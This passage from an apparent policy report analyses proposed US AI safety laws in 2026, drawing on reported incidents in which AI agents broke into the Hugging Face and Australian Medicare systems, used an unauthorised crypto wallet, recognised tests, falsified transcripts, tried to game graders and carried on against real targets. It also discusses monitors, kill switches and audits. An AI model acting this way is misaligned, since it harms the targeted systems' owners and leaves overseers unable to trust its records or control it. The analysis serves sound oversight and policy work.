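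The report would also have gone to the US Commerce Department, which would have had to decide whether to warn the Australian government. Congress could fix this by requiring developers to notify the victim as well, wherever the victim is.

Even a prompt warning may not reach the right people quickly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on documents that the Australian government tabled in November, reports that OpenAI sent its message to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, opened it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese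 publicly complained about OpenAI's delay, but also said the investigation would examine why government systems had not detected the intrusion.

OpenAI has since published a running list of incidents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) puts the count at 19 by mid-October, most of them from May or June. In one, a model used a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and made a payment on 26 June, which OpenAI discovered in September.

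The list was far from complete. When California sued OpenAI on 16 November, the Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) said the company had admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. Many may be trivial, but outsiders can't check.

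OpenAI said in September that developers "do not yet have a clear standard for how to report misalignment", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. That is a fair explanation when odd behaviour harms nobody, but a poor excuse for waiting a month to tell a government that an agent has been inside its server. A reporting law could set a short deadline for intrusions into other people's systems and a longer one for behaviour that stays inside the company.

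The delays also weaken the case for relying on liability, because victims can't sue over an intrusion they don't know about, and Australia's systems did not detect theirs. A developer that searches its records carefully and discloses what it finds may therefore face more lawsuits than one that never looks. A duty to monitor and report would reduce the advantage of not looking, so people who prefer liability have good reason to support such a duty.

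### Did any incident reach the bills' thresholds?

None of the reported incidents is known to have come close to the bills' usual threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The victims lost credentials, some private data and a good deal of staff time. The FRONTIER Act counts property damage, and it is unclear how much of these losses would qualify.

In November, outages at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase led to speculation that AI was responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* lists the known causes as a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. Officials and the companies had found no evidence of a malicious AI system.

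People who think existing remedies are enough have a reasonable argument. The known harm was modest, and the victims are identifiable and could sue. OpenAI paused some of its training and rebuilt its security without an order. California's suit, which relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law, asks a court to make OpenAI change how it tests models, so existing law can apply to conduct before release. But California filed four months after the attack, and its attorney general says OpenAI has not answered his detailed questions about the incidents.

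The small losses are weak evidence about the chance of a very large one, for the same reason that 50 harmless releases were in the earlier example. The incidents are better evidence of how the models behave. METR had been collecting such evidence before the summer. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and in 25 of them the agent both exceeded its task and took steps to hide something.

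Estimates of how much worse the next incident could be rest on judgment. Amodei wrote in September that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He runs a company that competes with OpenAI and has asked for regulation, and his forecast is hard to check. But one of the METR investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, also called the attack a major warning shot and thought it might be the last.

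### What a test can establish

Test results can lead a company to hold back a model. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorized. By November there were also reports of a delay to GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the business news site Inc. Russia (2026), but OpenAI had not confirmed that the delay was linked to the hacking incidents.

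OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 is good evidence that a developer will sometimes withhold a model when no law requires it. But OpenAI was under unusual pressure. California was investigating the company, and 25 attorneys general had just asked Congress for mandatory federal oversight of safety testing. OpenAI also chose the tests and the pass mark, and could have released the model anyway.

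Government testers have found similar behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulated network, with OpenAI's filters for hacking requests switched off. The Next Web reported that in 29.2% of runs the model completed an attack through a software supplier on targets outside its task, without being asked, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator could use such a clear difference between models tested under the same conditions to decide which one needs a closer look.

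A regulator cannot infer from the 29.2% how often the released product would do this, because customers get the model with the filters on. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software. A law that requires a test therefore has to specify which version to test. The stripped-down model is the right one to test if thieves might steal the weights, the developer plans to publish them, or staff will use the model without the safeguards. For a product that runs only on the developer's servers, the regulator needs results for both versions.

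Rare behaviour is harder to catch. Anthropic found six bad runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. If that were a model's true rate, a tester who did 1,000 runs would have about a 4% chance of seeing even one. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 23,500, the tester would need about 70,000 runs that resembled real use, with no failures. The figure is a rough guide because Anthropic's runs were not a random sample. Still, at that rate, an agent with millions of users could go wrong every day.

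Other failures appear only when the public starts using a model. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, published on OpenAI's alignment blog, Sheahan (2026) wrote that developers can learn only so much in a laboratory before deployment. She proposed finding the remaining problems by studying how users respond to the model. This supports those who want duties to continue after release, and it is a reason not to treat passing a pre-release test as proof of safety.

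The tests can also be faulty. The hacking test behind the Hugging Face attack had 898 tasks, and none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of them. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. A regulator using the test to measure ability would have counted some impossible tasks as failures by the model.

METR has a different problem with its best-known measure, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. It published the current version in January 2026. By May it was warning that its existing tasks didn't give reliable figures above 16 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. If a regulator had started writing that test into a rule in January, the test would probably have been out of date before the rule took effect.

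### Models that recognise a test

A test is a poor guide if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group 0.92. Much stronger models have come out since. Testers have less reason to trust a model's good behaviour if it can spot a test, though this ability does not prove that it will behave better during one.

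The agents in the Hugging Face case recognised the test, read about its design online and reasoned in writing about what the scorer would reward. They wrongly concluded that it would check how they had obtained each answer, and kept attacking for days although most of them already had an answer that would have passed. They also looked for ways to alter the record of their actions. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale.

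An assessor reading a transcript could see a harmless command where the agent had run something else. This is a serious problem for any scheme that relies on a developer's records, as the FRONTIER Act's does. The obvious remedy is to keep logs outside the model's reach and compare them with the transcripts. A law could require that without waiting for better science.

Anthropic's models made the opposite mistake. They were told that the exercise was a simulation with no internet access, and they mostly treated real companies as part of it. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its malicious package would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then reasoned that it was still in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real but carried on. The newest of the three models stopped when it recognised that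 its target was real. Anthropic thinks this might be a sign of progress, but warns against drawing strong conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

Automated graders can add their own errors. In one incident on OpenAI's list, a model bypassed access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital data. The grading model marked some of that model's answers correct and did not consistently flag the conduct. Training on such grades may reinforce this behavior. In another incident, on 6 October, a grader itself tried to upload fraudulent reports about its findings.

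### Would a legal duty get better tests built?

This gives opponents of pre-market standards a strong argument. Congress required drug makers and aircraft builders to use tests that scientists and engineers already had. Nobody has a comparable test for an AI catastrophe, and the available tests break, go out of date or measure a version of the model that customers never see. If Congress made release depend on them, a bad test could block a useful model or, worse, get a dangerous one officially approved.

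The reply is that companies will not build good tests until they need them, and the summer's incidents give this some support. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so it could have looked sooner. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags misconduct, but had not switched it on for the tests that led to the attack. The company says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

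That last claim deserves some caution because OpenAI used what it learned from the attack to improve the monitoring, and a monitor tuned on one incident should do well on that incident. Still, OpenAI had a usable tool and left it off, and a legal duty could have led it to turn the tool on.

OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule is much more like a car safety standard than a promise to avoid unreasonable risk would be, because an inspector can check the times of the alert and the pause. Congress could have similar rules written now for monitoring, containment and record-keeping, and none of them would require anyone to estimate the chance of a disaster.

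The reply is weakest on how to estimate that chance. Nuclear licensing began two decades before the first comprehensive study of severe accidents, so a legal duty may not produce a good estimate for a long time. Until then, an AI regulator could work from assumed accidents, as the nuclear regulators did. It could assume that thieves will steal the weights or that an agent will reach the internet, and require the developer to show that it could contain the damage.

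The two sides would then still disagree about what should happen when nobody can tell whether a model is safe. Under an approval rule, the developer couldn't release it, but under S. 2938 or the FRONTIER Act it could. Better tests would make inconclusive results less common, but for now they may well be the usual outcome, so it matters a great deal who has the burden of proof.

### Is the government ready?

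Even with $10 million a year and no permanent director, CAISI has done useful testing, mostly with companies' help. The bills would require much more. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have about six months to write its rules and then have to license IVOs, follow up on incident reports and defend emergency orders at hearings, with no new money for the office in charge.

METR's investigation gives some idea of the work needed to investigate one serious case. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They looked mostly at a single week. The review did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later takeover of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's response.

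If each of the 80 incidents that California cites needed the same computing, the total before salaries would be $32 million, more than three times CAISI's annual budget. Most were surely simpler, but The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full inquiry, including whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months. The 30 to 60 days that the American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency might be enough to run established tests, but probably not to explain a strange result.

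Private evaluators could do some of the testing. OpenAI announced a pilot in November that gives METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems, according to Inc. Russia. Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material on security or intellectual property grounds.

The evaluators also depend on companies inviting them back. METR admitted that it worried about discouraging companies from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and that this concern affected its judgment calls on drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry. The attorneys general asked Congress for roughly this arrangement, with government-led investigations, direct access to a company's records, and published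 findings.

Funding is the easiest of these problems to solve, and the June draft already proposed a much larger budget and fees on large developers. Hiring would take longer, since the companies want the same people. Congress could phase in the duties as the office grew, starting with incident reports and containment rules, which need fewer specialists than judging whether a model is safe enough to release.

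## September and October 2026: Senate bills, a voluntary accord and the developers' proposals

The summer's incidents gave Congress a strong reason to act, but it had very little time. In mid-September the House had one week left before a break lasting until after the midterm elections, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), and the Senate left about two weeks later. Two senators tried to act before the break by asking for unanimous consent, but each failed because one colleague objected.

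### The kill switch and the AI Safety Board

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, put forward the first bill on 16 September. His AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch, but the company would decide when to use it. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected that such an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software (News, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI instead, but Kennedy refused, saying that another study could delay action.

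Congress could largely meet Paul's objection by limiting the duty to models above the usual threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A more serious weakness is that leading developers can already switch off models that run on their own servers, as Anthropic did in June. Kennedy's bill would have left that decision with the developers' own staff. OpenAI could have stopped its hacking test two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but its on-call staff saw no need.

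On 29 September, Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* lists Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey, also Democrats, as co-sponsors. The bill would create an AI Safety Board and give federal reviewers access to frontier models 45 days before release.

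In a Reuters interview two weeks earlier, *'I'm not a doomer'*, Warner called talk of human extinction "over the top" but worried that a swarm of agents might take over a bank, a water system or a hospital. He thought a set of safety protocols was the only thing Congress could pass before January, and suggested British protocols as a template.

Ted Cruz objected, according to Warner's office. Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Warner promised to keep pushing the bill. Senators often ask for unanimous consent knowing they won't get it, because the request puts the objector on record.

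Cruz had his own bill to protect. He was negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and said that week that he wanted to move forward with her. If the Senate had passed Warner's bill, the two of them would have had less to bargain over. There was also a procedural reason to object, because a law that makes companies hand over their most valuable software deserves a hearing and a chance for amendments, and unanimous consent skips both.

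### What 45 days would cost

Suppose a company expects its model to be ready to ship in 30 days. If reviewers accept the nearly finished version today, the company can release it on day 45, which is 15 days late. If they need the finished model, the 45-day review starts on day 30 and the release slips to day 75.

Warner had introduced a different bill in July, S. 5061, which would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. The table compares the two periods, again assuming that each day of delay costs the developer and its users $2 million.

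| Access before release | Delay if reviewers accept a nearly finished model | Delay if they need the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| 21 days (July bill) | None | 21 days, costing $42 million |
| 45 days (September bill) | 15 days, costing $30 million | 45 days, costing $90 million |

In the earlier example, a safeguard produced a net gain of $50 million. If the review were certain to make the company add that safeguard, society would still be $20 million better off after a 15-day delay, but $40 million worse off after a 45-day delay. The review's net benefit therefore depends heavily on whether the review period can start before the developer has finished the model.

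Starting early has its own risk, because a developer could hand over a model in March and retrain it in April. Boeing similarly gave its flight-control software more power during development, and some of the officials who needed to know did not find out. Congress could let the clock start early but restart it if the developer makes a change that calls for a new risk assessment.

Access before release is also weaker than approval before release. King & Spalding's *from voluntary engagement to mandatory access* points out that the July bill does not make release depend on the NSA finishing its tests. The company could start selling on day 22 even if the testers had found something alarming. If the September bill works the same way, its reviewers would have more time to examine the model and persuade the company, but the company would still decide whether to release it. Congress would have to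 give the reviewers the power to block a release to turn either bill into an approval rule.

The July bill's other provisions show some of the choices any access law involves. The stated purpose of the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) is to improve tracking of AI security and safety incidents and risks. It would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within NIST and a public registry of models. It defines a frontier model by ability instead of training compute, covering any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that pose serious risks to national security, the economy or public safety. The board would design the tests for this.

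That definition would cover a dangerous model even if it was trained cheaply, but a company might not know that it had to give the NSA three weeks' access until somebody had tested the model. A cautious company would submit every model that came close to meeting the definition.

Developers would also have to provide the model's weights and the software needed to run it, so the theft objection to S. 2938 applies here too. The NSA has far more experience guarding secrets than most agencies, but in 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from it. Attackers soon used one of those tools to spread the WannaCry ransomware around the world.

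The minimum fine in the July bill is $100,000 for each day that a model stays available in violation, or $36.5 million for a full year. The minimum in S. 2938 is ten times as high. A company with billions in revenue might pay the July bill's fine rather than share its model weights.

### The draft by Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz

Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating their bill with John Thune, the Senate majority leader. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites sources who said the bill was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Thune's involvement explains much of that optimism, because the majority leader largely controls which bills reach the Senate floor.

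The senators had not published their draft, so this account relies on aides, lobbyists and the senators' short statements. The draft may have changed since.

The bill reportedly centres on a duty of care. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A few days later, Reuters reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) that the Commerce Secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps, and could send government auditors to test its products.

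The reported draft would apply negligence law's standard of reasonable care before any harm occurs. The Secretary could ask whether a company was taking reasonable care, and the company would have to prove that it was. That would be a big shift in the burden of proof, though only for companies the Secretary chose to ask.

Reuters could not find out what "reasonable" would mean. If Congress left the word undefined, a developer would learn what the word required from its first dispute with the government, much as the tugboat owners in *T.J. Hooper* learned about radios. Congress could tell Commerce to write minimum requirements for the things an inspector can check now, such as monitoring agents during tests, and leave the rest to judgment. Congress would also have to decide whether victims could rely on a breach of the duty when they sued, which would greatly help the parts supplier in the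 earlier example.

The government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters reported that the negotiators had not settled how this would work. The company could keep selling a model during the court case only if Commerce had to persuade a judge before blocking it.

The same part of the draft would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models. Neither Reuters' account nor Stan's makes clear which state laws the draft would preempt or whether the preemption would expire.

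The draft's scope is uncertain too. According to Stan, Cruz wrote that he was working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. A law limited to those threats would leave out hacking, the danger that had made the talks urgent, though Cruz may only have been giving examples.

Warner, who was reviewing the bill, described it quite differently from the anonymous sources. He told Reuters that much of it concerned reporting after an incident, and complained that "we can't wait to have an incident and then look back". That description does not fit well with a bill that lets the government block a release. He may have seen another version, or the blocking power may have been a small part of a long text. His remark is a good reason not to treat the reported terms as settled.

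Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models, and according to Stan, the main fight is over who runs the tests. By 29 September the talks had stopped. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Cruz as saying that he was frustrated, that the two sides did not yet agree, and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

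Because the Democrats won in November, Klobuchar and her party can now expect better terms if they wait, while Cruz has only until 3 January to reach a deal as committee chairman. Maria Cantwell, the committee's top Democrat, had also commented on the draft, and she proposed her own framework in November.

### What the coalition asked the Senate for

On 16 September, 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to Thune and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, about these negotiations. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), they asked that government, "not AI companies", set mandatory and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI. They also asked for compulsory independent evaluations and federal minimum standards that states can exceed.

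The broad group of signatories includes Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen, AI safety organizations such as the Future of Life Institute, and the Institute for Family Studies, a research group that many conservatives respect. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, signed as an individual.

The demand for government standards targets a weakness in laws that let a company decide how strict its own safety framework should be. Under the letter's proposal, evaluators would also examine models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally", which would have covered the research prototype in the Hugging Face attack.

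But the letter does not propose any standards or specify what should happen when a test gives no clear answer. It describes its demands as a minimum for a framework, so it did not need to settle every detail. Without these two details, though, no one can tell whether it calls for an approval rule or only stricter testing. Two people could support every demand in the letter and still disagree about whether the model that might help attack a water utility should go on sale.

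### The White House accord

Thirteen days after the letter, on the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, President Trump and six technology executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) lists Elon Musk, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI as the executives. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) instead names Sam Altman as OpenAI's signatory.

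The accord makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and sets out four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
- Internal teams that check whether the safeguards are working.
- Outside auditors.
- An independent committee of the company's board that hears about problems and how the company fixed them.

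As Common Dreams describes them, none of these layers requires a company to get a good result before it releases a model. The company from the start of this report could hire an auditor, learn that its safeguards were too weak to protect the water utility, tell its board and release the model the same day.

Asked whether the accord was binding, Trump answered, "I think it's morally binding." The accord has no legal force of its own, but a company that breaks a public promise can still face legal trouble. The Federal Trade Commission has brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in voluntary data-privacy programmes. The Commission could bring a similar case against an AI company that falsely told customers that outsiders audited its models.

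The board committee might matter more than it seems to, because it could expose directors to lawsuits. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who ignore warnings about a central safety risk. In 2021 a Delaware court let such a claim proceed against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX. A committee that receives written reports about a dangerous model would find it hard to claim later that it didn't know. However, the claim belongs to the company and its shareholders, not to the people the model hurts, and directors usually win such cases.

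The accord is weakest on auditors, because each company finds its own and can look for another if it dislikes the findings. METR's worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders back would fully apply. The accord is also voluntary, so it covers only those who sign it. Common Dreams reports that Microsoft had representatives at the gathering but does not list the company among the signatories.

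The administration favours self-policing. Trump had argued on 14 September that existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies, according to Reuters. He called the idea that AI would take over the world a "hoax", and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. According to the Associated Press, he sees the industry as critical to global competition and as a driver of the stock market. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush legislation on AI. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that he promised "steady hands" at the White House but no bill.

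The best argument for the accord is that companies could begin following it the next morning, while the first reports by licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act might not arrive for two and a half years. A voluntary agreement can also fill the gap without preventing a later law, and Zuckerberg himself called the accord "a start". In July 2023 seven AI companies made similar promises to President Biden, including outside testing before release, and the government's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic followed a year later.

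The claim that existing powers are enough is much harder to accept. The administration had to use an export-control letter of doubtful legality to act against Anthropic's models in June, and existing powers did not make OpenAI tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion sooner.

Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster". Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for every frontier developer, told the Associated Press that oversight becomes harder as models grow more powerful, because it is harder to understand why they act as they do. If she is right, an audit that a company can arrange to suit itself will become less useful each year.

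### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

OpenAI published a blueprint for federal policy in June and called for mandatory national regulation on 9 September, less than three weeks before it signed a voluntary accord. These positions are compatible, since a company can follow voluntary rules while it waits for mandatory ones. It may prefer mandatory rules because they also bind its competitors.

Altman had asked senators for licences in 2023 and for light regulation in 2025, so the September call moved OpenAI back towards its first position. It is hard to say how far, because "mandatory rules" could mean compulsory testing like that in S. 2938, under which a model that failed could still go on sale, or a licence like the one Altman described in 2023.

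Anthropic went further and drafted a bill, which Politico reported on 16 October that its representatives had been showing to members of Congress. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises that report and quotes an Anthropic spokesperson, who confirmed that the bill represents the proposals in the company's "Advanced AI Framework", published in June. The draft has circulated privately, and its reported terms come mostly from Politico.

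According to Baker Botts, the framework would apply to developers of very large models if they have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. This improves on the FRONTIER Act because the spending test alone would cover a laboratory that spent billions and earned nothing.

Under the draft bill, developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, report on new models, protect whistleblowers and tell Commerce about major incidents. Outside evaluators, registered with Commerce, would regularly review each developer and its models. The developer could pay its evaluator only if the payment did not depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act does not place this condition on its IVOs.

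An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have 72 hours to report it to Commerce. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control, and exceed the usual threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A model that could help someone make a chemical weapon would apparently not qualify.

Commerce could then ask a federal district judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. Anthropic had an interest in this clause because the Pentagon had banned the company in February and Commerce had suspended its two best models in June. The clause would also protect its competitors from an official with a grudge and spare every developer from having to satisfy several agencies with different ideas of what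 is safe.

If this had been the law in June, Commerce would have had to show a judge that Fable 5 created a foreseeable and imminent risk on that scale. Anthropic would have replied that far weaker models could produce the same exploit. The judge would probably have refused, and customers would have kept their access.

The company with the hacking model would also have a good chance of winning. The government could show that the model helps an amateur break into a water utility's network, and a successful attack might well injure more than 50 people. But unless the government knew of somebody planning an attack, it would struggle to prove that the danger was imminent.

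### Should the model stay on while the judge decides?

Charlie Bullock, the LawAI researcher who had strongly praised the FRONTIER Act, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and "more than other frontier labs have done", according to Reuters. He also considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The two differ most clearly in how they handle an emergency. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model and defend the order afterwards, whereas under Anthropic's draft the model would keep running until a judge agreed to stop it.

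Suppose the judge takes 30 days. At $2 million a day, switching off a harmless model costs $60 million. Leaving a dangerous one on has an expected cost of *pL*, where *p* is the chance that it causes a disaster during those 30 days and *L* is the loss if it does. Switching a model off is better if *pL* is more than $60 million.

*p* would have to exceed 6% for a $1 billion disaster, the smallest that would qualify under Anthropic's draft, but only 0.06% for a $100 billion disaster. So a rule that makes the government wait is sensible for the smaller catastrophes but much too cautious about suspending models for the largest.

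Anthropic's requirement that the danger be imminent makes waiting for a judge harder to defend. If the government has good evidence that a disaster is close, most of the risk may fall while the judge is still reviewing the case, and a month's delay could defeat the purpose of the power.

In ordinary federal cases, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours and keep it in force for up to 14 days before a fuller hearing. If the draft allows such orders, it would be only a few hours slower than the FRONTIER Act, and the developer would get an independent decision weeks sooner. If the draft rules them out, it would be unsuitable for a real emergency.

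Congress could keep most of the benefits of both a judge's independence and the power to act at once by letting the Secretary suspend a model for a few days and requiring a judge's agreement to extend the suspension. In this example, a five-day suspension would cost $10 million if the government turned out to be wrong, and it would give the judge time to read the evidence while the model was switched off.

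### Terms written by the companies they would bind

A month before Politico reported on Anthropic's draft, the September letter objected to this kind of proposal, arguing that technology companies "cannot be allowed to set their own rules" on safety. Hawley has made a similar complaint about letting AI companies help write regulations.

Congress has good reason to listen to the companies anyway. They know their models better than any congressional office does, and a definition of "loss of control" written by someone who has never watched an agent work may be useless. Baker Botts notes that Anthropic's draft borrows language from California's laws. Some of the draft's provisions, such as whistleblower protection and outside evaluation, would also burden Anthropic itself.

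But a self-interested company could accept the duties it already performs and soften only the few that could prevent a release. Anthropic already tests its models and publishes reports on them, so the duties to test and report would change little for it. The suspension clauses, which would affect it a great deal, are the ones most favourable to developers.

It is fairer to judge the draft by the letter's three demands than by who wrote it. The draft does well on independent evaluation, which it would make compulsory. It does badly on state law, because the letter asks for a federal floor and the draft would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", so its position is consistent only if the draft counts as a strong law.

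The draft as reported appears to fall short of the demand that government set the standards. Developers would write their own safety plans, and none of the reported terms gives Commerce the power to set minimum requirements for those plans, which the FRONTIER Act would grant. If the full text contains such a power, Anthropic could answer much of the criticism by publishing the text.

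## November 2026: proposals after the midterm elections

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress, ushering in a new era* (2026), citing Associated Press race calls. From January they will choose committee chairs, decide which bills get a hearing, and have the power to subpoena AI companies. President Trump can still veto bills. In an interview published the day before the vote, he said that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats won, and that "at some point we'll probably make deals".

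### What the new majority can do

With 56 Senate seats, Democrats need only four Republican votes to end a filibuster. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get those votes, since Republicans such as Hawley and Kennedy have already pushed for legislation. The veto is a much bigger obstacle, because Democrats could not override it alone even if they all voted to.

Congress can make a veto harder by adding an AI provision to a bill the government badly needs, such as an annual spending bill. Trump would then have to reject the whole bill to block the provision. He did reject a whole bill in December 2020, when he vetoed the annual defence bill partly because it did not repeal Section 230, and Congress overrode him within ten days. This route suits a short provision, such as a duty to report incidents or more money for CAISI. A full system of standards and audits has too many details to settle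 in the last days of a budget negotiation.

Any new law would also depend on the Trump administration to carry it out. Most of the bills give their strongest powers to the Commerce Secretary, and a power to suspend a model has little effect if the Secretary does not want to use it. Senate Democrats' power to reject the president's nominees does not let them make an official write strict rules. Congress could reduce this dependence by putting the main requirements in the statute and letting state attorneys general enforce them.

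The election results do not clearly show what voters want Democrats to do about frontier models. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers, so many of the 56% may have been thinking about electricity bills.

House Democrats have not settled who will handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, had not ruled out a select panel on it, but Lau and colleagues cite reports that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions. More than two dozen members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. The caucus can help write bills, but only a committee can formally vote to advance them.

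### Cantwell's framework

Maria Cantwell is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, which she led from 2021 to 2025. On 7 October, four weeks before the election, she published a six-point framework for AI legislation. It contains principles rather than legal text, and a committee aide said it might become more than one bill, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

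NIST would write safety standards for frontier models, including open-source ones. The standards would address risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and agents that escape a secure testing environment. Models that have dangerous capabilities, or that can improve themselves in ways that might bypass safety controls, would get closer review.

The government and outside experts would test these models continuously, and independent auditors would check whether developers met the standards. The aide suggested that tests involving biological and nuclear weapons might require government expertise, while outside groups could test whether agents deceive their operators. Continuous testing would catch some dangers that appear only after release, but it would need far more staff than a single round of tests before launch, and CAISI is already short of staff.

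Accounts of the framework differ on whether the audit must come before release. MeriTalk describes audits that verify a developer's safeguards before it releases a covered model, while Roll Call does not link the audits to release. The framework's wording explains the difference. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes an introductory passage under which models "should not be released until they have undergone an independent audit", but points out that the later section on auditing does not repeat this condition.

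The introduction makes Cantwell's aim fairly clear, but a bill would have to expressly prohibit launching a model before it passes an audit. A company whose model might help an amateur break into a water utility would then have to wait until an auditor had confirmed that its safeguards met the federal standards. If the bill allowed the audit to come later, the company could release the model before resolving any dispute with the auditor.

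Congress would also need a rule for models that are ready before NIST finishes its standards. Blocking them all would amount to a pause on new releases, while exempting them would let developers release increasingly capable models for a year or more.

### Would NIST's standards stay voluntary?

Cato likes Cantwell's reliance on NIST because firms normally adopt NIST's standards voluntarily. Companies help write the standards, and NIST updates them often. That description would fit S. 3952, the bill Cantwell co-sponsored earlier in the year, which directed CAISI to develop voluntary testing standards.

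The new framework appears to be mandatory. A committee aide told Roll Call that the sponsors had not yet worked out enforcement, but that penalties could be civil or criminal. Congress could hardly punish a company for ignoring optional advice, and an audit before release would have little purpose if the developer could disregard the standard.

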